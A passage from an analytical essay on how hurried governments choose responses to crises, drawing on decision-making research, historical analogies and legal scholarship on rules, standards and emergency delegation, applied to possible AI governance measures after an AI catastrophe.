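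It is unclear how much of this applies to people who negotiate for others, such as legislators and diplomats, who almost always have constituents to answer to. In *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, time pressure made people less competitive when they represented only themselves, but the effect differed when they had to answer to constituents.

### Threat and the familiar response

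The threat-rigidity thesis, which crisis researchers often use to explain why small groups consider few options, concerns danger more than deadlines. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that when individuals, groups and organisations face a threat, they take in less information and control passes to fewer people. Both changes push them towards the response they have learned best. The paper drew on existing research about stress, group cohesion and other subjects, and reported no new experiment.

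If the thesis is right, threatened officials should prefer what they know. For a head of government, that might be an executive order, which is simple. A financial regulator asked to deal with an AI company might impose capital requirements, licences and annual inspections, because that is how it has always dealt with banks. Both responses would fit the thesis equally well.

One direct test of the thesis, *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams*, assigned 120 people to 40 teams of three, each with a leader, an expert and a member with no power. Teams were more likely to name the expert as their most influential member when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was incompetent. This suggests that a crisis does not simply concentrate influence at the top. Teams tended to reach the correct choice in either case.

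That result is encouraging for complex proposals, because a competent specialist could explain one to the people in charge. But the task had a correct answer, and the teams could apparently tell whether their expert was competent. A cabinet cannot easily tell which of two well-qualified AI researchers to trust when one wants a pause and the other thinks it would be a disaster.

Other researchers have questioned how much the thesis explains. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed more than four decades of work and found that researchers often invoke the theory without keeping to its assumptions. It remains unclear which kinds of threat make people rigid and under what conditions. Researchers apply the theory loosely partly because the word "threat" can cover so much. Amabile and Conti (1999), for instance, applied it to a company that was cutting jobs. Job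 cuts threaten staff but unfold much more slowly than a cyberattack.

Organisations may also be able to train people out of rigidity. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends methods from crew resource management, which trains aircrews to share information and to speak up when a senior colleague is making a mistake.

### Experts who consider only one option

In all the experiments on choice, the researcher supplies the options. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) studied people who have to come up with their own. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, they interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years of experience, about difficult incidents the officers had handled. The researchers identified 156 points at which an officer could have done something else. The officers estimated that they had made 132 of these decisions in less than a minute.

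The officers compared two or more options in fewer than 12 percent of the cases. In 127 of the 156, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what one normally does in response. Most did not feel that they had made a decision. Klein and colleagues called this recognition-primed decision-making. The model's central claim, as stated in *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* on Klein's website, is that experience allows people to come up with a plausible option as the first one they consider.

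The option they recognise need not be simple. At a fire in a chemical plant, one commander chose a plan with several stages as easily as another officer might have chosen a single step. The usual choice was foam, which smothers burning chemicals. A novice might have applied it at once, or together with water, which would have diluted it. The commander saw that nearby storage tanks might explode, so he first cooled them with water, watched the steam and heat waves to judge when they were safe, then shut off the water and applied foam.

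These numbers may be inaccurate because the officers described their thinking from memory, in some cases years later, and the researchers had to infer many of the alternatives themselves. The researchers also did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. But the main finding is so lopsided that modest errors would not reverse it.

Recognition worked less well when the officers lacked experience. One fire, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had seen. In the researchers' table, officers compared options at 8 of the fire's 22 decision points and had to devise a new course of action at 4 more. The share of deliberated decisions given in their text is roughly 59 percent. Almost all the deliberation took place in groups, and the officer in charge eventually brought in consultants.

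A first AI catastrophe would probably be more like the pumping station than an ordinary house fire, because ministers have no experience of AI catastrophes. But if it took the form of a cyberattack or a bank failure, experienced officials might recognise it as one and respond as they usually would, even if the AI system made this case different in ways that mattered.

### AI crisis exercises

Exercises in which players act as a government during an AI crisis could test the claim more directly. The research organisation RAND has run many. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players formed a simulated committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about a virus designed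 with AI. Their 119 participants included senior government officials.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws together findings from 26 games played from June 2025 to February 2026. Its summary covers the issues, capabilities and "playbooks" (prepared plans of action) that players thought governments would need. The summary doesn't count the measures players chose, so we can't tell from it whether they preferred a pause to a licensing regime. In a post about the games, RAND's Rich Girven describes their purpose as preparedness rather than prediction.

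RAND's reported results suggest that pressure may lead to delay as well as to simple measures. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits Americans' anger about AI and then attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to establish who was responsible and to settle on a response in time to be useful. The report recommends preparing playbooks and deciding beforehand who has authority to do what.

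Exercises outside RAND are no more conclusive. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes a simulated Taiwan crisis with AI-backed cyberattacks, in which members and staff of two US House committees had to decide which networks to defend first and how to work with companies. They did not have to choose a rule for AI developers. HSToday's *Students Tackle Digital Armageddon* describes a student contest on a cyber crisis that was not specifically about AI. Some teams proposed graduated responses that depended on who was responsible and how severe the attack was, rather than a choice between attacking and not attacking. The teams had two days, and the judges gave marks for innovation, so they had both the time and a reason to propose something elaborate.

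A better test would give every team the same two proposals, one short and one detailed, and vary how long the team had to decide. Half the teams would receive the detailed proposal as a finished bill and half as an outline that still needed drafting. If teams in a hurry rejected the detailed proposal only when it was an outline, this would suggest that they wanted something ready to use.

### From students to cabinets

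How much pressure a deadline creates depends on how much time the task needs. In the gambling experiment, students without a limit looked at information for about 26 seconds per choice. The 15-second limit cut this to 8 seconds, roughly a third, and the 25-second limit cut it to about half. A minister who has a weekend to understand a 300-page bill may be under more severe pressure than either group with a limit, even though a weekend is far longer. But the experiments give no way to convert seconds spent on gambles into days spent on legislation, so we can't use them to predict when a cabinet would start to ignore most of what it knows.

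A cabinet can also divide the work. The single chooser in Payne's simulation performs every step in turn, but a government can have one ministry examine enforcement while another estimates costs. Staff can narrow the options before the minister sees them. The simulation included a similar rule, which eliminated all but three options and then weighed those in full. Under most conditions it was more accurate than elimination alone, but it was less accurate under the most severe time limit. With enough staff, a government might be able to use the more thorough method when one person would only have time for the quicker one.

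Above all, staff can prepare proposals before a crisis begins. Licensing did badly in the scored example mainly because it got 2 for being ready this week. If officials had already drafted the bill and hired some inspectors, so that licensing deserved a 7, it would pass the minimum on speed and enforceability, as the cap does, and beat the cap on everything except speed. The pause would still win, by 9 to 7, if the minister looked only at speed. Preparation therefore helps a complex proposal under moderate time pressure, but perhaps not when a leader cares only about how soon she can announce something.

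Preparation can also help negotiations. De Dreu (2014) argues that integrative agreements are mentally demanding to reach and that institutions can help by providing low-pressure settings. If states prepared agreements in advance, as Chatham House recommends, they could make the difficult trades before anyone faced a deadline, and leaders in a crisis would only have to decide whether to sign.

Laboratory findings apply less directly to legislatures than to cabinets. Hundreds of members have to vote, most will not read the text, and each may look first at a different attribute, such as jobs in the member's district or what party leaders want. No experiment on individual choice shows how these preferences would combine. Party leaders and committee staff also decide which texts reach a vote, so a member in a hurry may only be choosing between one bill and nothing.

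Whoever supplies that bill has considerable influence, and AI companies appear to understand this. According to *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately planning for the political reaction to a catastrophic AI event. They are focusing mostly on educating members of Congress, and they want to shape the legislation that American leaders would turn to afterwards. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios and do not treat any as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

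## Case studies of leaders reasoning from historical analogies

A hurried leader who has no proposal ready can still copy what a government did last time. Klein's fire officers mostly relied on past cases too, but they had long experience of fires, while a head of government may have faced one war or none. Leaders therefore tend to borrow from a few famous events. A template here means any past case, plan or legal form that leaders copy because they have no time to design a new one. It may be a single order or a programme with dozens of parts, so records of leaders who used templates can help distinguish a preference for familiar proposals from a preference for simple ones.

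### How a past event becomes a template

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong described how people reason from historical analogies in *Analogies at War* (1992). Someone notices that a present event shares a feature with an earlier one, remembers another feature of the earlier event, and infers that the present event will have it too. A minister might compare an AI accident with Chernobyl because in both cases operators lost control of a complicated technology. Chernobyl also harmed neighbouring countries, so the minister expects the AI accident to do the same. But the shared feature doesn't guarantee the inferred one. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* observes that such reasoning has the same weaknesses whether someone is choosing where to take a date or deciding whether to invade Iraq.

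Khong argues that leaders use analogies for six tasks:

1. to define the situation
2. to assess what is at stake
3. to find a remedy
4. to predict whether an option will succeed
5. to judge whether it is morally right
6. to identify its dangers

Leaders can use Munich, the most used analogy, for all six tasks. In 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, hoping to avoid war. A leader who sees a crisis as another Munich concludes that the aggressor's demands will keep growing and that a major war may follow. The leader's remedy is to stand firm. The leader expects this to work, believes it is right, and sees any concession as dangerous. None of these tasks depends on how simple the remedy is.

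### Vietnam, 1965

Khong tested his account on the decisions that took the United States into the Vietnam War. In early 1965, President Lyndon Johnson chose to bomb North Vietnam with gradually heavier strikes, over the other two main options of occasional reprisals and immediate heavy strikes. In July, he listed five options for the wider war: withdraw, carry on with the forces already there, bomb the North much more heavily, send the troops his commanders wanted and call up the reserves, or send those troops without calling up the reserves. He chose the last.

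Khong wanted to explain these particular choices as well as the general decision to fight. He thought the Korean War was the most important analogy. In 1950, communist North Korea invaded the South, and an American-led force drove it back, but China entered the war when that force approached the Chinese border. Officials who saw Vietnam as another Korea concluded that North Vietnam was an outside aggressor and that American troops could save the South. They also feared that an overly heavy attack would bring China in again. The analogy therefore supported intervention in a restrained form, which Johnson chose both times.

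The Munich analogy was a reason to reject withdrawal from Vietnam, but it gave little guidance on how to fight. George Ball, a senior State Department official, instead compared the war with France's defeat by Vietnamese communists at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. That comparison suggested that a Western army would fail however large it was, so the United States should cut its losses.

Withdrawal was the easiest option to state, though it would have been hard to carry out. Johnson's choice required continual decisions about targets and troop numbers. If Khong is right, the Korean precedent made this complicated middle course look sensible.

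Sceptics think politicians decide on other grounds and then look for a precedent that will persuade people. The political scientist Larry Berman, for example, argued that Lyndon Johnson avoided calling up the reserves because a national debate about the Vietnam War might have blocked his domestic reforms.

Khong replies that officials used these analogies in secret meetings and memos, where they had no public to persuade. He also argues that the Korean analogy explains why they chose a restrained intervention, while a general wish to contain communism would fit several options. Officials also held on to the comparison after Ball challenged it in a memo of October 1964. Ball pointed out that in Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate, a stable government to support and an open invasion to repel, and that it had none of these in Vietnam.

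The evidence from secret meetings is inconclusive, since advisers still had to persuade the president in private. The fit between Korea and the chosen option is more convincing, but Berman's explanation also fits a quiet, gradual build-up. Both explanations could be right. Fear of China may have ruled out the harshest bombing, and Johnson's domestic plans may have kept him from calling up reserves.

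### Cuba, 1962

When American spy planes found Soviet missile sites in Cuba, Kennedy and many of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. *Coercive diplomacy* describes this as the "quick, decisive" option. George Ball and others objected that a strike without warning would be like Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, adopted this argument.

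This analogy mattered mainly for the fifth of Khong's tasks, judging whether an option is moral. It made a strike look like something the United States could not decently do, but it didn't show that a strike would fail or suggest a blockade. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison was false because the United States had publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting such weapons in Cuba.

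After six days of secret discussion, Kennedy announced a naval blockade. This was the more complicated choice, and it might fail. Officials had to decide which cargoes to ban, where to stop ships and what to do if a captain refused. According to *coercive diplomacy*, Kennedy realised that a public demand to remove the missiles would put the Soviet leader's prestige at stake and could lock both sides into rigid positions. A small group under extreme pressure passed over the simplest forceful option, at least as a first step.

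Some scholars think the Pearl Harbor comparison was enough to make Kennedy reject an immediate strike. That is hard to establish, because he also learned that the air force could not promise to destroy every missile. But the comparison was probably more than public relations, because in his televised speech Kennedy appealed to the lessons of the 1930s instead.

Much of the popular story of the Cuban missile crisis comes from people with reputations to protect. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* accuses memoirists around Kennedy, including Robert Kennedy in *Thirteen Days*, of creating "often false history". Recordings of the meetings confirm that the group discussed Pearl Harbor. They also show Robert Kennedy wondering on the first day whether to stage an incident like the sinking of the *Maine*, the warship whose loss in 1898 helped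 to start the Spanish-American War. He used that precedent in favour of an attack, but within days he had also used Pearl Harbor to argue against one.

The administration also kept secret its assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. Later leaders who took the crisis as a lesson in firmness were therefore relying on an account that left out this concession.

### Swine flu, 1976

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught officials at Harvard to use history more carefully. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they treat the Cuban missile crisis largely as a success and the American swine flu programme of 1976 as a warning.

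Early that year, a soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Tests linked the virus to the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed around half a million Americans. Health officials pressed for a quick decision because manufacturers needed months to grow a vaccine in eggs. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The experts he consulted included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines.

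The feared pandemic never came. The government suspended vaccinations in December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine and some had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis.

Ford's goal could be stated in one sentence, but the programme was elaborate. It needed manufacturers, state health departments and clinics, and Congress had to pass a liability law because insurers would not cover the manufacturers. The programme was also familiar, because people feared a repeat of 1918 and knew about mass vaccination from the polio campaigns. A cautious alternative was to produce the vaccine and store it until the virus began to spread. That would have postponed the hardest part, but officials would have had to decide beforehand how much spread would justify starting vaccinations.

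Neustadt and May's *Thinking in Time* recommends starting with three lists of what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed. In March 1976, officials knew that one soldier had died of swine flu and that the virus had infected others at his base. It was unclear whether it would spread further. Many people presumed that if it did, it would be as deadly as the 1918 flu.

The next step is to list how the present resembles the remembered event and how it differs. The 1918 and 1976 viruses seemed related, and both outbreaks had affected young soldiers. But in 1976 there was no world war moving crowded troops between continents, and doctors had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many influenza patients in 1918. Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new evidence would make the group change its plan, a question they named after Russell Alexander, a doctor on the government's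 advisory committee. An agreed answer might have made it easier to stop at stockpiling vaccine when no further outbreak appeared.

The lists are useful, but they do not settle which differences matter, and people can also use them to defend or attack an analogy instead of testing it. Ball's memo on Korea was a similar exercise and failed to change the policy. In June 1965, Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, compared the American position in Vietnam with France's in 1954 and stressed the differences, which helped the case for staying.

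### When analogies guide and when they constrain

Annika Brändström, Fredrik Bynander and Paul 't Hart asked how analogies affect the options leaders consider. Their article "Governing by Looking Back" (2004), which Boin reprinted in *Crisis Management*, calls an analogy enabling if it widens the range of things leaders can think of or do, and constraining if it narrows that range, though neither effect is necessarily good.

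In one of their two cases, an analogy had both effects. In January 2000, Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party was about to enter Austria's government. Over one weekend, the leaders of the other 14 European Union countries agreed to threaten Austria with diplomatic sanctions. Many people compared Haider with Hitler, and a conference on the Holocaust in Stockholm a few days earlier had made the comparison especially vivid. The comparison helped the governments act together, partly because none of them wanted to appear soft on Haider.

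The comparison also drew attention away from a closer precedent. In 1986, foreign governments had threatened to cut diplomatic contacts with Austria if voters elected Kurt Waldheim, who had lied about his service in the German army. Waldheim won with 54 percent of the vote. Brändström and colleagues found no evidence that the 14 leaders considered this failure. The leaders also couldn't judge from the comparison with Hitler whether early sanctions would work, because nobody had firmly opposed him before the war. The Freedom Party joined the government anyway, and the 14 lifted their sanctions after seven months.

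The other case is from Sweden, where a Soviet submarine ran aground near Karlskrona in 1981. The Swedes detained it and won a propaganda victory. When the navy detected signs of another submarine in Hårsfjärden bay in 1982, officials tried to repeat that success. They had prepared an order to detain the vessel, centralised their public statements and even looked for suitable press centres along the coast, but they never found a submarine.

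Officials gave little thought to whether forcing a submarine to the surface might kill its crew. They didn't consider scaring it away, which would have been less risky. A fruitless hunt in 1980 was more like the situation they faced, but the victory of 1981 was a more appealing memory.

Brändström and colleagues describe six roles for an analogy. As a filter, it helps leaders interpret events. As a teacher, it supplies guidelines, and as a weapon, it helps them persuade others. It becomes a prison when it narrows their thinking too early. A blind spot is a relevant precedent they overlook, and a trauma is a memory so painful that it overshadows everything else. An analogy can have several roles at once. Some European leaders both believed the comparison with Hitler and used it to put pressure on doubters, so it may be a mistake to ask whether an analogy shaped a decision or merely justified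 it.

The researchers also propose five conditions that make leaders more likely to use a past event: it is recent, it resembles the present, they lived through it, it left a deep impression, or it fits their organisation's procedures and interests. The list does not include simplicity, and the conditions are hypotheses from two cases that the researchers chose for illustration.

### Familiar proposals and simple ones

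The Swedish case is the clearest example here of leaders choosing a familiar but complicated plan over a simpler one. Scaring the submarine away would have required less than forcing it to the surface, detaining it and managing an international dispute, but officials were used to the idea of capture. The Austrian case cannot separate the effects of simplicity and familiarity, because the sanctions were easy to announce and the comparison behind them was familiar to everyone. The Swedish and swine flu cases show that leaders can respond to a crisis with an elaborate plan when they think they have seen the problem before.

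Familiarity can also make a complex proposal easy to describe. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. A minister can grasp "an IAEA for AI" in seconds without knowing how inspectors would do their work. If the minister then backs the idea, an observer might attribute the support to the proposal's brevity even though the famous name mattered more.

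To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to classify proposals separately by familiarity and complexity. A compute cap set in FLOP, for example, has few parts but would be unfamiliar to most politicians, while licensing has many parts but is familiar from banking and medicine. If hurried politicians chose licensing even when drafts of both proposals were equally ready, familiarity would be the better explanation.

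### The templates in AI proposals

Nuclear treaties are common templates for AI governance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* describes a November 2025 draft agreement between the United States and China to prevent superintelligence, and names precedents for most of its provisions.

The first is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which implies that states should renounce a dangerous technology. But the treaty is also a bargain in which five states could keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, and the others gave up the right to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise to pursue disarmament. MIRI's draft forbids superintelligence to everyone, including the two leading countries. It copies the renunciation but not the exchange, though it does allow narrow uses of AI such as medical diagnosis. States would therefore need another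 reason to join, chiefly their own fear of the technology.

Using the IAEA as a template implies a permanent body with inspectors, cameras and sensors. The agency can check whether nuclear material has gone missing, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place. MIRI accepts that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, and would focus on chips. Chips fit the analogy better because a few companies dominate their production. As with a pause, inspectors would still have to verify what the chips were doing, and under the draft a facility would have to close if they could not.

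An analogy with arms control implies that two rivals declare what they have and let each other check. The draft's rules for inspecting sites and sharing information follow START I, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. But governments controlled the missiles under START I, and companies own most advanced AI chips. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which MIRI says is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Inspectors would have to deal with many civilian owners who have no part in a military rivalry.

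For chip factories, the draft borrows from the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range and let inspectors watch the entrance to a missile plant. Those plants were on American and Soviet territory, but TSMC, which makes most AI chips, has most of its factories in Taiwan, and only a Dutch company makes its most important machines. An agreement between the United States and China could not open all these factories to inspectors without help from others.

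The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets a state request a challenge inspection at short notice if it suspects another of cheating. A similar rule in an AI agreement might deter secret training of models, but a right to inspect has little value if governments are afraid to use it. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years in force. A US-China agreement could have the same problem, since each side might fear a request in return.

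Financial regulation offers a looser model. In 2023, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" in *Foreign Affairs*, modelled partly on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments created in 2009 by strengthening a ten-year-old forum. The Financial Stability Board brings national authorities together to watch for dangers and agree on standards, but it cannot compel them to act. That works tolerably well in banking because most countries already have regulators who can discipline a bank, but many have no comparable authority for AI. Central banks can also lend to a bank in trouble, whereas there is no obvious equivalent for a dangerous model that people have already copied.

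An actual AI incident might remind leaders of something other than nuclear weapons. Under the five conditions of Brändström and colleagues, an AI-assisted cyberattack would probably remind them of earlier hacks, and a virus designed with AI would probably remind them of COVID-19. Both kinds of event are recent, and many officials have lived through them. Nuclear weapons may be more frightening, but few of today's leaders helped negotiate the Cold War treaties. Advocates who want a crisis to lead to inspections might therefore have to make the nuclear comparison familiar beforehand, as the Stockholm conference unintentionally did with the comparison between Haider and Hitler.

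## Legal analysis of fixed rules and flexible standards in hurried lawmaking

Whether leaders copy an earlier response or devise a new one, whoever drafts the law must choose how much to settle now and how much to leave to others. Legal scholars often discuss this as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is a rule, because it fixes in advance exactly what drivers may not do. "Drive safely" is a standard. Drivers have to work out what it requires, and a court may later decide that they got it wrong.

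A speed limit, which is a rule, and "drive safely", which is a standard, are both short enough to fit on a road sign, so we could not predict from a preference for short laws which one a hurried government would choose. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when the law is given content, not by how simple or detailed it is. Rules are given content before people act, and standards afterwards. A tax code consists mostly of rules but runs to thousands of pages, while a judge applying "drive safely" might consider only the car's speed, or also the weather, the traffic and the state of the tyres.

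### The cost of writing and applying a law

Kaplow's main argument is about how much work rules and standards require. A rule usually takes more work to write, because the legislature has to find out beforehand where the line should be. Setting a speed limit, for example, means studying accidents, braking distances and traffic. Legislators who write a standard can skip this work, but drivers, lawyers and judges then have to do some of it each time the question arises.

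Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and let r and s be the costs of applying each of them to one case. Over n cases, the rule costs R + rn and the standard costs S + sn. If the standard costs more per case, the rule is cheaper overall when

n > (R − S)/(s − r).

Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply in each case, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 to apply in each case. The rule is cheaper overall only if there are more than 20 cases, since (100 − 20)/(5 − 1) = 20. With 10 cases, the rule costs 110 in total and the standard 70. With 50 cases, the rule costs 150 and the standard 270.

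A speed limit is worth working out because millions of people drive, but few companies train frontier models, which on cost alone favours a standard. If six companies each had to make one decision under the law, the standard would cost 50 and the rule 106. But n is the number of decisions, not companies. If each company had to assess four training runs a year, the first year would produce 24 cases, enough to make the rule slightly cheaper. The law's duration therefore matters too, since a measure that will expire in three months may never produce enough cases to justify the work of writing a good rule.

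Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can cheaply find out what it requires, whereas under a standard they may guess wrong or not bother to ask. This matters less for a large AI company with its own lawyers than for a start-up. But under a standard, a large company can also exaggerate the cost of a precaution when arguing that the precaution was unreasonable, because it knows the true cost better than any court.

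Standards have a further weakness when the harm could be catastrophic. They work partly because people fear a later judgment, but that fear is a weaker deterrent for a company that a disaster would bankrupt, since it couldn't pay for the damage. Even a good ruling on what "reasonable care" means might come too late to prevent the harm.

### Picking a line in a hurry

Most of the 100 in the example pays for finding the right line. A legislature that has only a week can't do that research, however much it is willing to spend. It can pass a standard, or it can choose a number in minutes without the research.

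Suppose that an arbitrary rule costs only 5 to write. Ignoring mistakes, it is cheaper than the standard for any number of cases. But if mistakes under the rule cost 10 more per case than mistakes under the standard, the rule costs 5 + 11n for n cases and the standard costs 20 + 5n. The rule is more expensive by the third case, and after 20 cases it has cost 225 against 120. The more often officials apply a rule, the better value it becomes if it was well researched, and the worse if it was badly chosen. An arbitrary line therefore makes most sense as a stopgap, which is how AI Futures Project presents its proposed pause.

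A fixed rule can be over-inclusive, forbidding harmless conduct, or under-inclusive, permitting dangerous conduct. A speed limit of 30 forbids driving at 35 on an empty, dry road but permits driving at 29 past a school in thick fog. A legal compute threshold could likewise cover a large but harmless model and exclude a smaller, dangerous one.

Kaplow's distinction suggests that when a rule fits a danger poorly, much of the problem comes from keeping the rule simple, though critics often blame rules as such. Legislators could exempt ambulances from a speed limit, and lower the limit near schools and in fog. It would still be a rule, and it would fit the danger better. But each exception takes time to think of and draft, which a hurried legislature lacks, and gives lobbyists an opportunity.

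### Lines that rivals can agree on

States that distrust each other have another reason to prefer fixed rules. If two rival governments promised "responsible development" of AI, each would judge its own conduct, since no court could force either to accept a different interpretation.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 how people can coordinate without trusting or even talking to each other. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange it beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Neither choice was better than many others, but each stood out, which made it a focal point.

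Schelling thought focal points also help adversaries limit a war. In the Second World War, the European armies refrained from using poison gas on the battlefield. Everyone could understand a limit of "no gas", whereas "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. If one side had crossed that line, there would have been no other obvious place to stop.

By this reasoning, a complete halt to training would be a stronger focal point than any particular compute cap. A cap of 10^26 FLOP is a round number, but so is 10^25, and each government would want the one that suits its own companies. But a limit that stands out is no use if one side cannot accept it, and a state that is behind in AI has a reason to object to a halt that leaves its rival ahead.

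Countries can agree on a numerical limit and still disagree about whether someone has broken it. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Scientists could only roughly estimate the size of a foreign explosion from its seismic waves, and American officials later accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two countries had negotiated the detailed measurement protocol they needed to check compliance with this simple limit.

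### Why legislatures delegate in emergencies

A legislature can delegate a decision to an official or agency instead of enacting a rule or a standard. Judges normally ultimately decide what a standard requires, but under a broad delegation they tend to defer to the official or agency.

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), Posner and Vermeule argue that broad delegation is practically inevitable in a serious crisis. They compare American lawmaking after the 11 September 2001 attacks with the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion to rescue banks. In both cases, a visible event revealed a threat that most people had known little about. Experts disagreed about the threat and could not explain it well to politicians, and a general view emerged that the executive needed more freedom to act.

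Posner and Vermeule base their explanation on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who thought that legislatures "come too late" to crises. Before a crisis, legislators have little reason to prepare, because nobody can tell who would gain or lose from a law about a remote danger. This uncertainty makes it easier to write a fair law, but it also means no group of legislators pushes hard for one. Once the crisis begins, a legislature with two chambers, many committees and hundreds of members can't keep up with events. The executive acts first, citing old statutes or vague claims of inherent power, and then asks for more authority while people are still afraid. Legislators who know how poorly they understand the situation can do little more than amend the request.

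The opposing view, which they call Madisonian after James Madison, is that the executive may act only after public debate and with the legislature's permission, except for brief periods when the legislature has no time to meet. They consider this view hopelessly optimistic in a crisis.

If hurried legislators prefer flexible standards to fixed rules, a crisis may not produce the compute cap that some people expect. Legislators who don't know whether to set the limit at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP can let a minister decide. They can do the same with the terms of a licensing regime. Proposals that settle these details in advance would fare worse, whatever their length.

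The evidence is narrower than the claim because both episodes took place in the United States under the same president. An earlier article by Vermeule (2008) provides a partial check by comparing the American response to the attacks of 2001 with Britain's Terrorism Act of 2006, which followed the London bombings. He found that the politics were similar and that executives in both countries got less than they wanted. He argues that such behaviour can be rational, in that a legislature revises its estimate of the danger as evidence comes in and delegates power accordingly.

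But a panicked legislature would delegate too. The two explanations are easier to tell apart after the danger recedes, when a rational legislature should take power back. Posner and Vermeule themselves describe why this is difficult. Congress passed several laws to restrain presidents after the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, but it lost the will to enforce them as new presidents took office, the coalition behind the laws broke up and public anger faded.

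Schmitt argued, more radically, that law can't constrain a government in an emergency at all, because "the precise details of an emergency cannot be anticipated" (quoted in Criddle, 2010, *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*). The premise is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A legislature that can't foresee the next attack can still decide how long an emergency power will last, who must receive reports on its use and what officials may never do with it.

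### The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force

The Authorization for Use of Military Force is an example of a short emergency law that sets almost no fixed rules. Both chambers of Congress passed it on 14 September 2001, three days after the September 11 attacks, by 98 to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House of Representatives. President George W. Bush signed it on 18 September.

The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force fits on less than two printed pages, and the sentence that grants the power is about 60 words long. It lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organisations or persons that he determines planned, authorised, committed or aided the September 11 attacks, or harboured those who did. The purpose is to prevent them from committing further terrorism against the United States. The text names no enemy or country, sets no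 end date, and leaves the president to decide who is covered.

Congress removed language from an early White House draft that would also have allowed force to "deter and pre-empt" any future terrorism or aggression, whether or not it was connected to the attacks. Posner and Vermeule conclude that the administration lost some control over the drafting of both this law and the Patriot Act, a much longer statute on surveillance and policing that Congress passed the following month. Congress pushed back substantially on the president's request but still handed over a great deal of power beyond what the law had allowed before the attacks.

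Representative Barbara Lee, the only member to vote against the law, called it a blank cheque without a time limit. Later events largely supported her view. Presidents of both parties relied on the law for operations in countries including Yemen, Somalia, Libya and Syria. They read it to cover "associated forces" of al-Qaeda, a phrase that does not appear in it. In 2014, the Obama administration used it to justify attacks on Islamic State, although the group's predecessor had joined al-Qaeda only in 2004 and al-Qaeda's leaders had since disowned Islamic State. The law was still in force more than two decades after the September 11 attacks.

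The law's few limits had some effect. Posner and Vermeule recount that the administration also tried to use the law to justify surveillance, an argument that critics widely rejected. The administration was more successful on detention. The Supreme Court took up no major challenge to its counterterrorism policy until 2004, when the main opinion in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* found that the Authorization allowed the government to detain enemy combatants, though they had to have some chance to contest the facts. The court became bolder as the sense of danger faded. In 2006 it ruled against the government's military commissions, and in 2008 it ruled that Guantánamo prisoners had a right to challenge their detention, but it did not order anyone's release.

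The Authorization fits the claims that short measures pass quickly and last. But it lasted partly because presidents could apply it to new enemies without asking Congress to amend it. The survival of such a law is not evidence that it works, or even that today's legislators agree with how the government uses it.

The law could have been narrower and about as short if it had named al-Qaeda and the Taliban, covered only Afghanistan and expired after two years. Legislators would have had to decide who the enemy was while the investigation was still under way, and the president might have been unable to pursue al-Qaeda elsewhere. But he could have asked Congress for more authority, and members would have had to vote on each new war.

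### Laws with an expiry date

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires someone to examine how the law is working, but the law stays in force whatever the review finds. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014), Romano argues that financial laws made in a crisis should routinely have a sunset clause and a review. She also wants regulators to have the power to waive requirements and try out alternatives on a small scale.

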